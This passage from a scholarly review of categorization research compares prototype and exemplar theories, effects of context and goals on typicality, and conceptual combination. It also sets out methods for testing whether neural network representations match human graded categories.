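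The unseen prototype 1111 is this design's closest equivalent to Posner and Keele's unseen dot patterns. It differs by one feature from four of the five A items, so the exemplar model with 0.3 per mismatch gives it a 0.86 probability of being called A, higher than for the practised item 1110. Volunteers called it an A 94% of the time with the cards and 98% with the faces. In the card experiment, no volunteer recognised it as new. Good performance on an unseen prototype therefore does not prove that anyone has stored a prototype.

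The context model can also account for the pattern of forgetting, if memories become less distinct over time and the similarity factors rise. Raising the factors from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the predicted score for the practised item 1101 from 0.90 to 0.69, but for the unseen item 1111 only from 0.95 to 0.81. The practised item drops further because its score depended on its own memory trace, which is now more easily confused with a B item that differs by one feature. In 1986 the psychologist Douglas Hintzman extended this idea with a model that stores only a separate trace of each experience, and it reproduced many of the findings that had seemed to require an abstracted average.

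### Early and late in learning

Most of these experiments had tested people only after long practice on a handful of items. Smith and Minda argued that anyone would memorize the items under those conditions, and that early learning might look different. They used larger categories of seven six-letter nonsense words each. One pair of prototypes was "gafuzi" and "wysero", and the other members differed from their prototype by a letter or two. In one version, each category also contained an exception that looked like a member of the other category. For example, "wysezo" belonged with "gafuzi".

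Students classified the words with feedback for 392 trials, and Smith and Minda fitted both models to each student separately, in blocks of 56 trials. They scored a fit by the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the student's answers, summed over the 14 words, so lower is better. In the first three blocks the prototype model fitted better, with 0.49 against 0.54 for categories with exceptions and 0.46 against 0.54 for those without. A second experiment ran for 560 trials. By its last three blocks the exemplar model was well ahead, at 0.30 against 0.65 with exceptions and 0.20 against 0.43 without. (The prototype model's early lead appeared this time only for categories with exceptions.)

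To judge the size of the prototype model's early lead of 0.05 to 0.08, Smith and Minda simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes and 500 who used only exemplars, then fitted both models to all of them. The prototype model led by 0.07 for the simulated prototype users, about the same as for the students, so the students' early answers are consistent with using prototypes alone. Simple rules based on one or two letters fitted the answers far worse than either model.

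For smaller categories that were harder to tell apart, the exemplar model did better from the beginning. How people learn thus seems to depend on the material, and memorizing helps when there are few items and similar ones can belong to different categories. Everyday categories such as birds have many members and are easy to tell apart, so they are more like the categories for which the prototype model did well early on. But people have also had years of practice with birds, and in these experiments practice favoured the exemplar model.

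In 2000 the same two psychologists reanalysed 30 sets of results from the 5-4 categories. They argued that most of the exemplar model's advantage came from the practised items, which people classify better than they would if they relied only on an average. A prototype model did about as well once it included some memory for exact repetitions. They also objected to the design because, as Zubek and Kuncheva recount, it has few items and several are ambiguous. In one experiment that used it, only 36 of 96 people completed even one errorless run in 32 attempts. Results from a task that most people fail to learn may be poor evidence of how people learn everyday categories such as "bird".

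Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied that these comparisons had mixed up what people store with how they choose an answer. The basic exemplar model assumes that someone whose memories favour A by 85 to 15 will answer "A" 85% of the time. Many people would just say "A" nearly every time. One can allow for this by raising the similarity totals to a power $\gamma$ before taking the ratio:

$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in A} S_{ij}\right)^{\gamma}}{\left(\sum_{j \in A} S_{ij}\right)^{\gamma} + \left(\sum_{j \in B} S_{ij}\right)^{\gamma}}.$$

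With $\gamma = 2$, the exemplar model's probabilities for 1010 and 1110 rise from 0.85 and 0.71 to 0.97 and 0.86. Nosofsky and Zaki found that adding $\gamma$ let the exemplar model account for the results that Smith and Minda had held against it. That finding alone is weak evidence for the model, because an extra adjustable number makes any model easier to fit. Stronger evidence came from new items they added to the experiments, for which the exemplar model predicted people's answers better than the prototype models did.

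A parallel argument concerned dot patterns. In one common version of the task, people study distortions of a single prototype and then say which test patterns belong with them. Acceptance rises more steeply towards the prototype than the exemplar model predicts, which Smith and Minda took as evidence that people store an average. Zaki and Nosofsky attributed much of this steepness to learning during the test. Because the test included the prototype and many patterns close to it, what people learned favoured patterns near the prototype. Typicality gradients measured this way may therefore partly reflect the choice of test items.

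The exemplar model has the better record on these tasks, but this doesn't show that people use exemplars from the start or in every task. Classification also depends on how people receive the information. When experimenters tell learners the typical features and then show them examples, classification follows a mixture of similarity to the stated prototype and similarity to remembered items. Children learn about birds in both ways, by seeing them and by hearing that birds have wings and fly.

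### Between one average and every example

A learner could also keep a few summaries per category and create more when needed. In 2004 Bradley Love, Medin and Todd Gureckis published a model called SUSTAIN that does this with clusters. Each new item activates the cluster it most resembles, and the model predicts that cluster's category. If the prediction is right, the cluster's centre moves a little towards the item. If it is wrong, the model creates a new cluster at the item's position. The model also learns which features to attend to.

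A simplified version, with equal attention and plain averaging, can be run by hand on four of the 5-4 items. The first item, 1110, is an A and starts a cluster. The second, 0000, is a B, but the only existing cluster predicts A, so 0000 starts a B cluster. The third, 1010, is one mismatch from the A cluster and two from the B cluster, so the model correctly predicts A and moves the A cluster's centre to the average of its two members, (1, 0.5, 1, 0). The fourth, 1100, is 1.5 from that centre and 2 from 0000, so the model again predicts A. This is wrong, so 1100 starts a second B cluster. After four items, category A has one prototype averaged from two items, and category B has an ordinary member and a separately remembered exception.

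Someone learning about real animals might similarly rely on general impressions of mammals and birds until they call a bat a bird, are corrected, and remember bats separately from then on. SUSTAIN thus behaves like a prototype model for regular categories and like an exemplar model for irregular ones, and the order of the items affects the clusters it forms. Researchers have also built exemplar models as neural networks and trained them on the same tasks.

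### What exemplar theories leave out

Everything so far concerns only the ability to assign an item to one of two categories. Murphy (2016), in *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?*, grants that remembered examples matter in experiments of this kind and in some everyday judgments. But he reviews several important phenomena that nobody has proposed an exemplar explanation for, and concludes that there is no exemplar theory of human concepts in a broad sense.

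Murphy had made part of the case earlier, in *The Big Book of Concepts*, his 2002 survey of the field. According to Beebe's review, Murphy thought exemplar theory does better than prototype theory in most direct comparisons, but perhaps because experimenters choose small, weakly structured categories that are hard to learn. He thought exemplar theory had more trouble with the basic level, with concept learning in infants and with induction, which means extending what one knows about some things to others.

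Remembered examples alone don't explain why people find it most natural to call a robin a bird, because each remembered robin is an example of a robin, a bird and an animal. General facts are also hard to explain this way. Rips, Smith and Medin (2012) note in *Concepts and Categories* that someone who knows that all trees contain xylem, and that hawthorns are trees, can deduce that hawthorns contain xylem without remembering having seen it in any tree. They also give the invented phrase "trout flashlight", which most people would take to mean a flashlight for catching trout, even though nobody remembers any trout flashlights to compare it with.

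Exemplar theorists have a partial answer. Medin and Schaffer claimed only that classification judgments don't depend on general information about categories, not that people lack such information. They also cited evidence that people use examples to test general statements, rejecting "All birds are canaries" by thinking of a robin, and perhaps accepting "All birds lay eggs" after recalling several birds that do. Hintzman assumed that what people learn through language goes into the same memory store as everything else, so being told about xylem would leave a trace like any other experience. But his 1986 theory dealt only with learning from examples, and drawing a conclusion about hawthorns from a stored sentence takes something besides similarity. Murphy's verdict seems right on this evidence. A prototype theory at least has a summary to which such facts could be attached, but a plain average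 of features isn't enough for the deduction either.

### How many points stand for a category

Prototype and exemplar theories differ less on classification than decades of argument suggest. Zubek and Kuncheva compare both with the nearest-neighbour classifier, a standard program that stores labelled points and gives a new item the label of the closest one. They argue that, from a purely technical perspective, the theories differ only in how many points represent a category, with prototype theories using one and exemplar theories using all of them.

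Many models lie between the simple prototype model, which stores one average for each category, and the full exemplar model, which stores every item. They divide a category's items into groups and store the average of each group. Five items can be grouped in 52 ways and four items in 15, so even the small 5-4 categories allow 780 different sets of stored averages, counting the prototype and exemplar models. Wolf Vanpaemel and Gert Storms have built a model that includes all such groupings.

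Engineers faced the same choice because storing and searching every point is slow. One family of methods, called condensing, adds a training item to the store only if the items already there would misclassify it. This tends to keep cases near the boundary, including exceptions. Another method, error editing, deletes any item that its nearest neighbours would misclassify, which leaves the cases deep inside each category. Applied to the 5-4 categories with three neighbours, error editing deletes 1110, because two of its three nearest neighbours are Bs, but keeps 1010, even though 1110 is closer to the prototype.

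A model's behaviour depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance as well as on the number of stored points. If the factor per mismatch is 0.9 instead of 0.3, every stored item counts almost equally, and the exemplar model gives 1110 a probability of 0.576 and 1010 a probability of 0.574. Like the prototype model, it then very slightly favours 1110, the item closer to the prototype, although it still stores all nine items.

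## Experiments on context, goals and background knowledge

Experimenters who invent a category also choose its features, so learners only have to decide how much attention to give each one. Nobody chooses the features of everyday categories such as beverages or birds for the learner, and people think about these categories for different reasons at different times. Several psychologists have therefore tested whether an everyday category's typicality gradient changes with the situation.

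### Beverages at a truck stop

In 1983 Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben had people read a category name in a sentence and then rate the category's members. One sentence described two secretaries gossiping during a midmorning break "as they drank the beverage", and participants rated how well each drink fitted their idea of what "beverage" referred to. Dieciuc and Folstein (2018), in *Typicality*, give the resulting order as coffee, tea, milk. When the sentence was about a truck driver having a beverage and a donut at a truck stop, the order was coffee, milk, tea. Cows and goats were typical animals when the sentence was about milking one, and horses and mules were typical when it was about riding one.

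People rated milk as more typical than tea in the truck stop context, even though tea is more like coffee. So they don't seem to have simply thought of coffee in both contexts and rated the other drinks by their similarity to it. Ratings made without any sentence didn't predict the ratings in context either. Roth and Shoben concluded that context completely restructures typicality.

Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, objects that the participants may have switched categories. They may have rated the drinks as examples of "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning", in which case their concept of a beverage need not have changed. This is a fair defence of the idea that people store stable concepts, but not of a fixed gradient, because predicting which drink a reader has in mind still requires the rest of the sentence.

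### Things to take from a burning house

*Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) gave that name to categories that people make up to serve a goal. One example is things to carry out of a burning house, which might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket, though these have little else in common. Such categories cut across the clusters of features that birds or chairs share, and most people have rarely thought of them before. If typicality came only from long experience with a category, the members of an ad hoc category should differ little in how typical they seem.

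Categories that people make up to serve a goal also have a graded structure. Barsalou gave 12 students short stories, such as one about Roy, who has double-crossed the Mafia and can't stay in Las Vegas. The students circled the items they thought belonged to a category ("ways to escape being killed by the Mafia"), then ranked all six items from best example to worst. The average agreement between two students' rankings was 0.87, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Much of that agreement came from the easy distinction between members and non-members, but it was still 0.54 among clear members alone. Students also disagreed about whether some items, such as moving to Reno, belonged at all.

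A second experiment compared nine ad hoc categories with nine of Rosch's. Twenty students named the first four members of each category that came to mind, and other students rated six members for typicality.

| Measure (average per category) | Rosch's categories | Ad hoc categories |
|---|---|---|
| Different members among the 80 named | 20.3 | 37.0 |
| Share of students who named the most popular member | 84% | 56% |
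| Agreement between two students' typicality ratings | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of typicality ratings with how often students named a member | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Students agreed less about which examples to name for the ad hoc categories, but they agreed just as much about how typical each example was. Barsalou's explanation is that people work out typicality on the spot by comparing each item with the idea of the category, which they can do even for a category they have never used before.

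People may compare items with different things depending on the category. In 1985 Barsalou tested several predictors of typicality, including similarity to the other members and closeness to an ideal, a property that serves the category's purpose. The ideal for "things to eat on a diet" is zero calories, an extreme far from the average food. Similarity to other members predicted typicality best for common categories such as birds. For goal-based categories, closeness to the ideal and people's estimates of how often an item turns up as a member of the category both predicted typicality much better than similarity did.

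Barsalou also tried to change the basis of typicality while keeping the members the same. Students read descriptions of imaginary people, including how often each one jogged and read the newspaper. Some students learned that the two groups were physical education teachers and current events teachers, and their typicality ratings followed jogging and newspaper reading. Others learned that the groups were "Q programmers" and "Z programmers", and their ratings followed overall resemblance. Scott replies that the students who learned about teachers already had concepts of such teachers, whereas the others were learning new categories. This objection weakens the experiment as evidence that a single concept changes, but the finding that a name alone can determine which features affect typicality ratings still stands.

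### Weedy trees and sacred fish

*Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) tested whether averages govern typicality in a natural category, where no goal is involved. In the study, 24 tree experts and 20 novices rated 48 trees as examples of "tree". Similarity to other trees did not determine either group's ratings. The novices mostly gave high ratings to trees they had heard of. The experts, who were taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers, all gave lower ratings to weedy trees. The taxonomists and landscapers also gave higher ratings to tall trees.

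The experts may instead have preferred tall trees because these differ most clearly from a neighbouring category, bushes, as Rosch and Mervis would predict. Weediness is harder to explain that way, and so are results from fishing experts in Wisconsin. Menominee fishermen considered sturgeon and trout the most typical fish, while European American fishermen chose game fish. Dieciuc and Folstein point out that the researchers measured average similarity separately for each culture, so differences in which fish people had seen can't explain this result.

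Most typicality norms come from undergraduates, who may know little about trees or fish. Their typicality gradients may partly reflect that ignorance. Researchers can easily mistake a gradient based on familiarity for one based on family resemblance if they don't measure both.

### How much one person agrees with another

In unpublished work that Barsalou summarised in 1987, the average correlation between two people's typicality ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 across 20 groups. When people rated the same items again, up to a month later, their new ratings correlated with their earlier ones at about 0.80. Barsalou concluded that stable concepts in long-term memory are a fiction created by theorists.

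Rosch's correlations of 0.97 and above, which compare group averages, are compatible with these figures. If the average correlation between two raters is $r$, the correlation one expects between the average ratings of two groups of $k$ people is

$$R = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

Splitting Rosch's 209 students in half gives two groups of about 104. Even if $r$ is only 0.30, the formula gives 31.2/31.9, or 0.98. Averaging over many people thus produces a very reliable gradient that may describe any one of them poorly.

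Some evidence suggests the instability is modest. Scott notes that people's ratings changed mainly for items of middling typicality, and changed less when people ranked the items instead of scoring them. Scott also tested whether the typicality gradient comes from the list people are shown. One group rated items in booklets with one category per page, and another rated single items on a screen, with ten categories mixed together. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.90 or more in all four categories they shared, which is good evidence that the list doesn't matter much. But both groups saw only a category name, without a situation, so the experiment doesn't address how a situation can change ratings, as the truck stop did for tea.

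Wenchi Yeh and Barsalou compared ratings made with and without a specified situation. Without one, different people's ratings correlated at 0.45 on average, and the same person's ratings two weeks apart correlated at 0.81. When the researchers specified a situation, these correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.88. Some of the disagreement about category names presented alone may therefore come from people imagining different situations.

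A situation doesn't always have such an effect. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) asked people to categorize items for either a technical or a practical purpose, and the instructions made a significant difference only when they also implied a concrete setting. In a department store, for example, people were less inclined to count a television as furniture, because the store would sell it in the electronics section. (This is a change in membership judgments, which is a stronger effect than a change in typicality.)

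Brain disease provides some of the best evidence for a stable component. People with semantic dementia gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, starting with atypical cases. When asked to draw animals, patients have drawn a rhinoceros without a horn and a duck with four legs. Dieciuc and Folstein propose that long-term memory contains a fairly stable typicality gradient based on shared features, and that a person's current task can add another based on how well items fit the goal. Their proposal fits both bodies of evidence, although they can only speculate about when each gradient controls a judgment. Truman and Kutas (2024), in *Flexible Conceptual Representations*, report that the view of concepts as flexible has gained support over the past decade.

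### Is China like North Korea?

Typicality might change with context because similarity does. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky published evidence that similarity doesn't behave like distance, which is the same in both directions. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Tversky explained this with a formula called the contrast model, in which shared features raise similarity and unshared ones lower it:

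$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the feature sets of the two things, $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Suppose someone knows five features of North Korea and ten of China, and the two countries share four. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.2$ and every feature counting equally, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 0.8 − 1.2, or 2. The similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 4.8 − 0.2, or −1. The order matters because the unshared features of the country named first get more weight, and China has more unshared features than North Korea.

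Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so by itself it can't reproduce asymmetric judgments. A spatial representation may still be compatible with them. Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries could come from symmetric similarity combined with a bias towards particular items, such as well-known ones.

Tversky also asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% of participants chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky argued that people group the choices first. Politics stands out when Poland is present, so they group Poland with Hungary, since both were then communist. When Norway is present, they group it with Sweden by geography.

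The simpler explanation is that similar options split the vote. Poland takes choices from Hungary, and Norway takes them from Sweden. The two communist countries together get 51% in the first version, and Hungary gets 60% in the second, a much smaller change. In 2014 Ellen Evers and Daniël Lakens repeated these studies and found a small effect, which disappeared when they prevented vote-splitting. Research on goals gives stronger support for the claim that similarity depends on context. *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality* (Bloch-Mullins, 2018) cites an experiment by Barsalou in which naming a category, such as things that "can be a pet", raised people's similarity ratings for pairs of its members.

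### Plums and lawnmowers

Murphy and Medin argued in a 1985 paper that similarity can't by itself explain why people have the categories they have, because it depends on which features count. For example, a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and less than 10,001. Neither existed ten million years ago, and neither can hear well. Plums and lawnmowers have endless features in common and endless differences, so whether they are similar depends on which features someone counts. Defining the relevant features as the ones people use to categorize would be circular, because similarity was supposed to explain categorization. On Murphy and Medin's account, people use background knowledge to select the relevant features.

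The attention weights in exemplar models don't explain how people select features, since they only adjust the importance of features that an experimenter has already picked. Rosch's answer was that some features, such as feathers, wings and nests, occur together in the world, and that people form categories whose members are as alike as possible and as different as possible from everything else. Bloch-Mullins replies that some biologists tried to classify organisms without any theory by giving every feature equal weight, and found indefinitely many ways to divide an organism into features and no reason to prefer one. Perception must narrow the choice somewhat, because people can see colours and shapes but can't see that plums didn't exist ten million years ago. But perception doesn't explain why shape matters more than colour for kitchen tools.

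In 1994 Murphy and Paul Allopenna tested how background knowledge affects learning by teaching people to tell two kinds of vehicle apart from lists of features. When the features fit a theme, one kind might be green, lightly insulated and driven in jungles, and the other white, heavily insulated and driven on glaciers. People learned these categories much faster than ones whose features were equally informative but formed no theme. In 2000 Audrey Kaplan and Murphy found a benefit even when each item had only one feature related to the theme. A model that learns only from how often features occur would learn the themed categories no faster than the unthemed ones.

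In 1989, Lance Rips tried to separate categorization from similarity. He asked people to consider a round object about three inches across, midway in size between the largest US quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. They judged it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they know the mint makes quarters in one size. In another experiment, people read about a birdlike animal that came to look like an insect after living near toxic waste. They judged it more similar to an insect but still more likely to be a bird.

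Both results are weaker than they look. A learner who had noticed only that pizzas vary in size and quarters don't would also choose the pizza, without knowing anything about mints. In 1994 Edward Smith and Steven Sloman could reproduce the difference only when participants explained their reasoning aloud, and it disappeared when the description added a typical feature of quarters, such as a silver colour. Hampton and others repeated the animal experiment in 2007. When separate groups rated typicality and membership, the two kinds of judgment no longer diverged. People can evidently use knowledge to overrule similarity, but they don't always do so.

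Machery (2009), in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, argues from such mixed results that someone who knows about dogs typically has a prototype of dogs, a set of remembered dogs and a causal theory of dogs, and often uses them in separate mental processes. When the processes disagree, people should be slower and less consistent. If this is right, an experiment whose results are best explained by remembered examples isn't evidence against prototypes in general. Machery thinks psychologists should probably give up the word "concept". Bloch-Mullins disagrees, arguing that none of the rival theories fully explains even the findings that suit it best. On that view, judging similarity requires causal knowledge to select the features to compare, so similarity and causal knowledge can't belong to separate kinds of concept.

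### Pet fish

People can form categories by combining words, and this provides a strict test of any theory of graded concepts. Fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, lets something belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. Its standard rule for "and" takes the lower of the two degrees, so an animal is a pet fish only to the extent that it is both a pet and a fish:

$$c_{\text{pet fish}}(x) = \min\big(c_{\text{pet}}(x),\, c_{\text{fish}}(x)\big).$$

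In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected that a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or of a fish. The table applies some possible rules to invented degrees.

| Animal | Pet | Fish | Lower of the two | Product | Average | Plausible human rating as a pet fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Salmon | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
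| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The standard rule works for salmon and dogs but can never rate the guppy above 0.6 as a pet fish. Multiplying the two numbers gives the guppy an even lower score. Averaging them can't give a score above the higher number, and it makes a dog a pet fish to degree 0.5. Osherson and Smith also pointed out that the standard rule leads to contradictions. If something is an apple to degree 0.4, it is a non-apple to degree 0.6, so the rule makes it "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.4, when the answer should be 0.

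The guppy example depends on treating typicality as graded membership. Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee argued in 1995 that the two should be treated separately. A pet guppy is fully a pet and fully a fish, so the rule correctly makes it fully a pet fish, however unusual it is as a pet. This reply removes the counterexample but leaves typicality unexplained, and it doesn't help with the apple, whose membership is in doubt.

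Defenders of prototypes have instead suggested that people build a new prototype for the combination. In a 1988 model by Smith, Osherson and others, "red" changes the colour in the apple prototype to red and makes colour count for more. Combinations of two nouns are harder to model, because they can have features that neither noun supplies. Rips and colleagues suggest that the prototype of a pet bird is something like a parakeet, which may match neither the typical pet nor the typical bird. Hampton found that people also say that pet birds live in cages, which they presumably know from having seen some.

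In studies published in 1988, Hampton asked people to judge whether items belonged to each of two categories separately and then to their combination. People often accepted an item as a member of the combination after rejecting it from one of the categories, a result called overextension. For example, they judged that chess was not a sport but was "a sport which is a game". This can't happen under a rule that sets an item's membership in the combination to the lower of its degrees of membership in the two categories. Hampton proposed that people merge the features of both categories into one prototype, so chess's strong fit as a game can make up for its weak fit as a sport. A feature that one category strictly requires can still exclude an item, which is why dogs don't count as pet fish.

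People may also relax their standards when an item has to satisfy several requirements at once. Overextension does become more common when the combination contains three categories, as this explanation predicts. The phrase "a sport which is a game" may also change what people take "sport" to mean. Someone who thinks of athletics when judging chess alone could understand the phrase as any organised contest, much as Scott supposes that people reading about secretaries no longer thought of beverages in general. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, notes that a single term can have a strict definition for scientific or legal purposes and a looser everyday meaning. Someone can therefore answer both questions about chess sincerely while using "sport" in slightly different senses.

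## What it would mean for a representation to match a graded category

Matching a graded human category can mean at least six things, which run roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Grouping: the network puts the same items together as people do.
2. Order: it ranks the members of a category from most to least typical as people do.
3. Spread: its answers on borderline items vary as much as people's do.
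4. Similarity: it represents the same pairs of items as alike.
5. Learning: after a few examples of a new category, it classifies further items as people do.
6. Context: its judgments change with the situation as people's do.

### Measuring each kind of match

To test grouping, researchers cluster a network's embeddings without using the category names, then compare the clusters with human categories. A common score is adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models this way and found that the models' best layers matched human categories fairly well, with scores of about 0.55. But when they ranked items by cosine similarity to the category's name, the order hardly matched human typicality for most models, with Spearman correlations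 below 0.2.

A network can also get the order right and the spread wrong. Suppose it gives "chair" a 0.99 probability of being furniture, "lamp" 0.97 and "bookends" 0.95, while only 60% of people accept bookends. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, recommend comparing whole distributions of answers, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

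$$D = \sum_a p_a \ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}.$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of people who give answer $a$, and $q_a$ is the network's probability for it. For bookends, this gives 0.6 ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05), or 0.56. A network that assigned 0.5 instead of 0.95 would score 0.02, and one that assigned 0.6 would score 0, a perfect match.

A 60–40 split in people's answers can arise because each person wavers or because people hold firm but opposite views. For example, people disagree about the colours of a dress in a famous photograph, although each person is sure of what they see. Ying and colleagues, who give this example, therefore recommend asking individuals for graded answers as well as comparing populations.

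Even the right probability for every item leaves similarity open, because a probability is only one number. Bookends and carpets might have the same probability of being furniture, and a network could represent them as nearly the same thing. The odd-one-out task tests this by asking which of three items is least like the other two. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, turn a network's similarities into choices with a softmax:

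$$P(a \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}},$$

where $S_{bc}$ is the similarity of the two items left over and $T$ sets how decisively the model chooses. If a robin and a sparrow have a similarity of 3, each has a similarity of 1 to a bat, and $T$ is 1, the model picks the bat with probability 0.79.

Two learners can judge the similarities between items identically and still learn a category differently. On the 5-4 categories, a learner who stores the average of each category finds 1110 easier than 1010, while a learner who stores every card finds 1010 easier, although both see the same matches and mismatches between cards. Testing whether a network learns as people do therefore requires teaching both the same new category and comparing their answers item by item, including on items that neither has seen.

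A network could pass that test with a fixed context and fail when the context changes. Roth and Shoben's readers ranked tea above milk in the sentence about the secretaries, but reversed the two in the sentence about the truck stop. A network that always ranked the drinks coffee, tea, milk would have a Spearman correlation with the readers' rankings of 1 in the first context and 0.5 in the second. It would average 0.75 while ignoring context entirely. A better measure would compare how much each drink's score changes between the two sentences with how much people's scores change.

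The six kinds of match aren't strictly cumulative. A network could reproduce the effect of the truck stop on tea and milk but wrongly rank both above coffee.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of human typicality wouldn't correlate perfectly with a set of ratings, because people disagree and sometimes answer carelessly. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given how much the raters agree. Researchers often estimate it by splitting the raters into two random halves and correlating the halves' average ratings.

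Suppose that correlation is 0.60. The whole group is more reliable than either half, and the formula that accounted for Rosch's high correlations, with $k = 2$, gives

$$R = \frac{2 \times 0.60}{1 + 0.60} = 0.75.$$

This value, 0.75, is the correlation to expect between the whole group's averages and those of another group of the same size. Noise in both groups lowers it. If each group's averages correlate at $c$ with the ratings that an unlimited number of people would give, the two groups correlate with each other at $c^2$. So $c$ is $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87, which is the ceiling for a model whose scores contain no noise. A model that correlates at 0.52 with the actual ratings would correlate at about 0.52/0.87, or 0.60, with perfectly reliable ones.

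When the model's scores are noisy too, the ceiling is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *From sound to source*, a comparison of how people and models recognise everyday sounds, uses this formula. If the model's reliability is 0.90, the ceiling in the example falls to 0.82.

A noise ceiling is only an estimate. In *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*, predictions exceeded the estimated ceiling in 176 of 1,012 cases, partly because some reliability estimates were probably too low. A ceiling also applies only to people like those in the sample. Rosch's split-half correlations imply a ceiling of at least 0.99, but her bird ratings agreed much less well with Uyeda and Mandler's.

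When a task asks people to choose an answer, researchers can measure how well the majority choice predicts each person's choice. Avitan and Golan used data from 30 people who judged the same 1,000 odd-one-out problems. The majority choice of the other 29 people matched each person's choice 67.8% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. A model that predicts 60% of choices is therefore only about 8 percentage points less accurate than the majority.

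This kind of ceiling treats disagreement as noise, which is wrong if the aim is to match the spread of answers. If 60% of people call bookends furniture, a model that always outputs "yes" matches 60% of their answers. No fixed answer could do better, so the model reaches the ceiling without representing the disagreement.

### One gradient, several possible sources

A typicality gradient doesn't show which kind of representation produced it, because prototype, exemplar and linear-boundary models can all produce one. A prototype model scores an item by its distance from the category's average, and an exemplar model scores it by its total similarity to remembered members. A linear-boundary model stores only a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, that separates one category from another, and it scores an item by how far it lies on the category's side. *Relations between prototype,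 exemplar, and decision bound models of categorization* (Ashby and Maddox, 1993) works out how the three kinds of model are related. The last layer of an ordinary image classifier is closest to a linear-boundary model, since it computes each score as a weighted sum of features.

Suppose items vary in only one feature. The members of category A lie at 1, 2 and 3, and those of category B at −1, −2 and −3. The prototype of A is 2, and the natural boundary is 0. The table also includes a new item at 10. Its exemplar columns use the generalized context model with a sensitivity of 1.

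| Item | Distance from A's prototype | Total similarity to A's members | Exemplar model's probability of A | Linear-boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.74 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 10 |

The prototype model ranks 2 as the best member of A. The linear classifier ranks 3 as the best member, and it scores the item at 10 higher still, though nothing like it has appeared before. The exemplar model can rank either 2 or 3 first, depending on the measure. 2 has a higher total similarity to A, but 3 has a higher probability of being classified as A because it is further from the members of B.

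A prototype model can even turn into a linear one. If it scores an item by how much closer it is to A's prototype than to B's, using squared distances, the score is

$$(x+2)^2 - (x-2)^2 = 8x,$$

which rises steadily with $x$, just as the linear classifier's score does. So before comparing a network's gradient with people's, a researcher has to decide whether typicality means being close to one category or being far from its rivals. People seem to use both, and for goal-based categories they often favour an extreme, such as zero calories.

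Every column of the table ranks item 2 above item 1, so an experiment that used only those two items would find either that all the models matched people or that none did. Maddox and Ashby (1993), in *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization*, found a similar problem with human learners. When the members of each category followed a bell curve and the best boundary between categories was linear, the boundary model and a version of the exemplar model fit the results about equally well.

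Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, tested the three theories against each other using photographs. Participants saw five pictures from one category and chose the most and the least typical. Inbar and Golan applied each theory to the internal representations of five image networks, which gave 15 candidate models. The best was a prototype model, which predicted both choices 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing and a noise ceiling of 32.75%, though it wasn't significantly better than every other model. The linear-boundary models were the most accurate at naming the category but not the best at predicting typicality.

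When Inbar and Golan used one of the 15 candidates to generate artificial answers, only that candidate reached the ceiling, so the theories do make different predictions. But all the candidates were too far from people's answers for those differences to show much about which theory is right.

Researchers can make a network's representation more like people's by fitting it to human judgments, but this makes it harder to tell what the network originally had in common with people. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices by reweighting and mixing each network's features. They then used each adjusted network to generate artificial choices and fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch. Even with millions of choices, the network that had generated the data was the best predictor less than 80% of the time. That is far above the 5% expected by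 chance, but in a real comparison, where the true source may not be among the candidates, the best predictor could easily be the wrong network.

### What learning features produces

Mathematical theory can help predict which gradient a network will learn. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved the equations of learning for deep linear networks, whose layers compute only weighted sums. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network learns to output the item's features, such as flying.

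Some features tend to occur together across items, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition divides the data into such patterns, each with a strength $s$. The network comes to represent each pattern as an axis. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality, $v_i$, as its position on the axis, and the prototype as a list of weights, $u_m$, one for each feature. Typicality and prototype determine each other:

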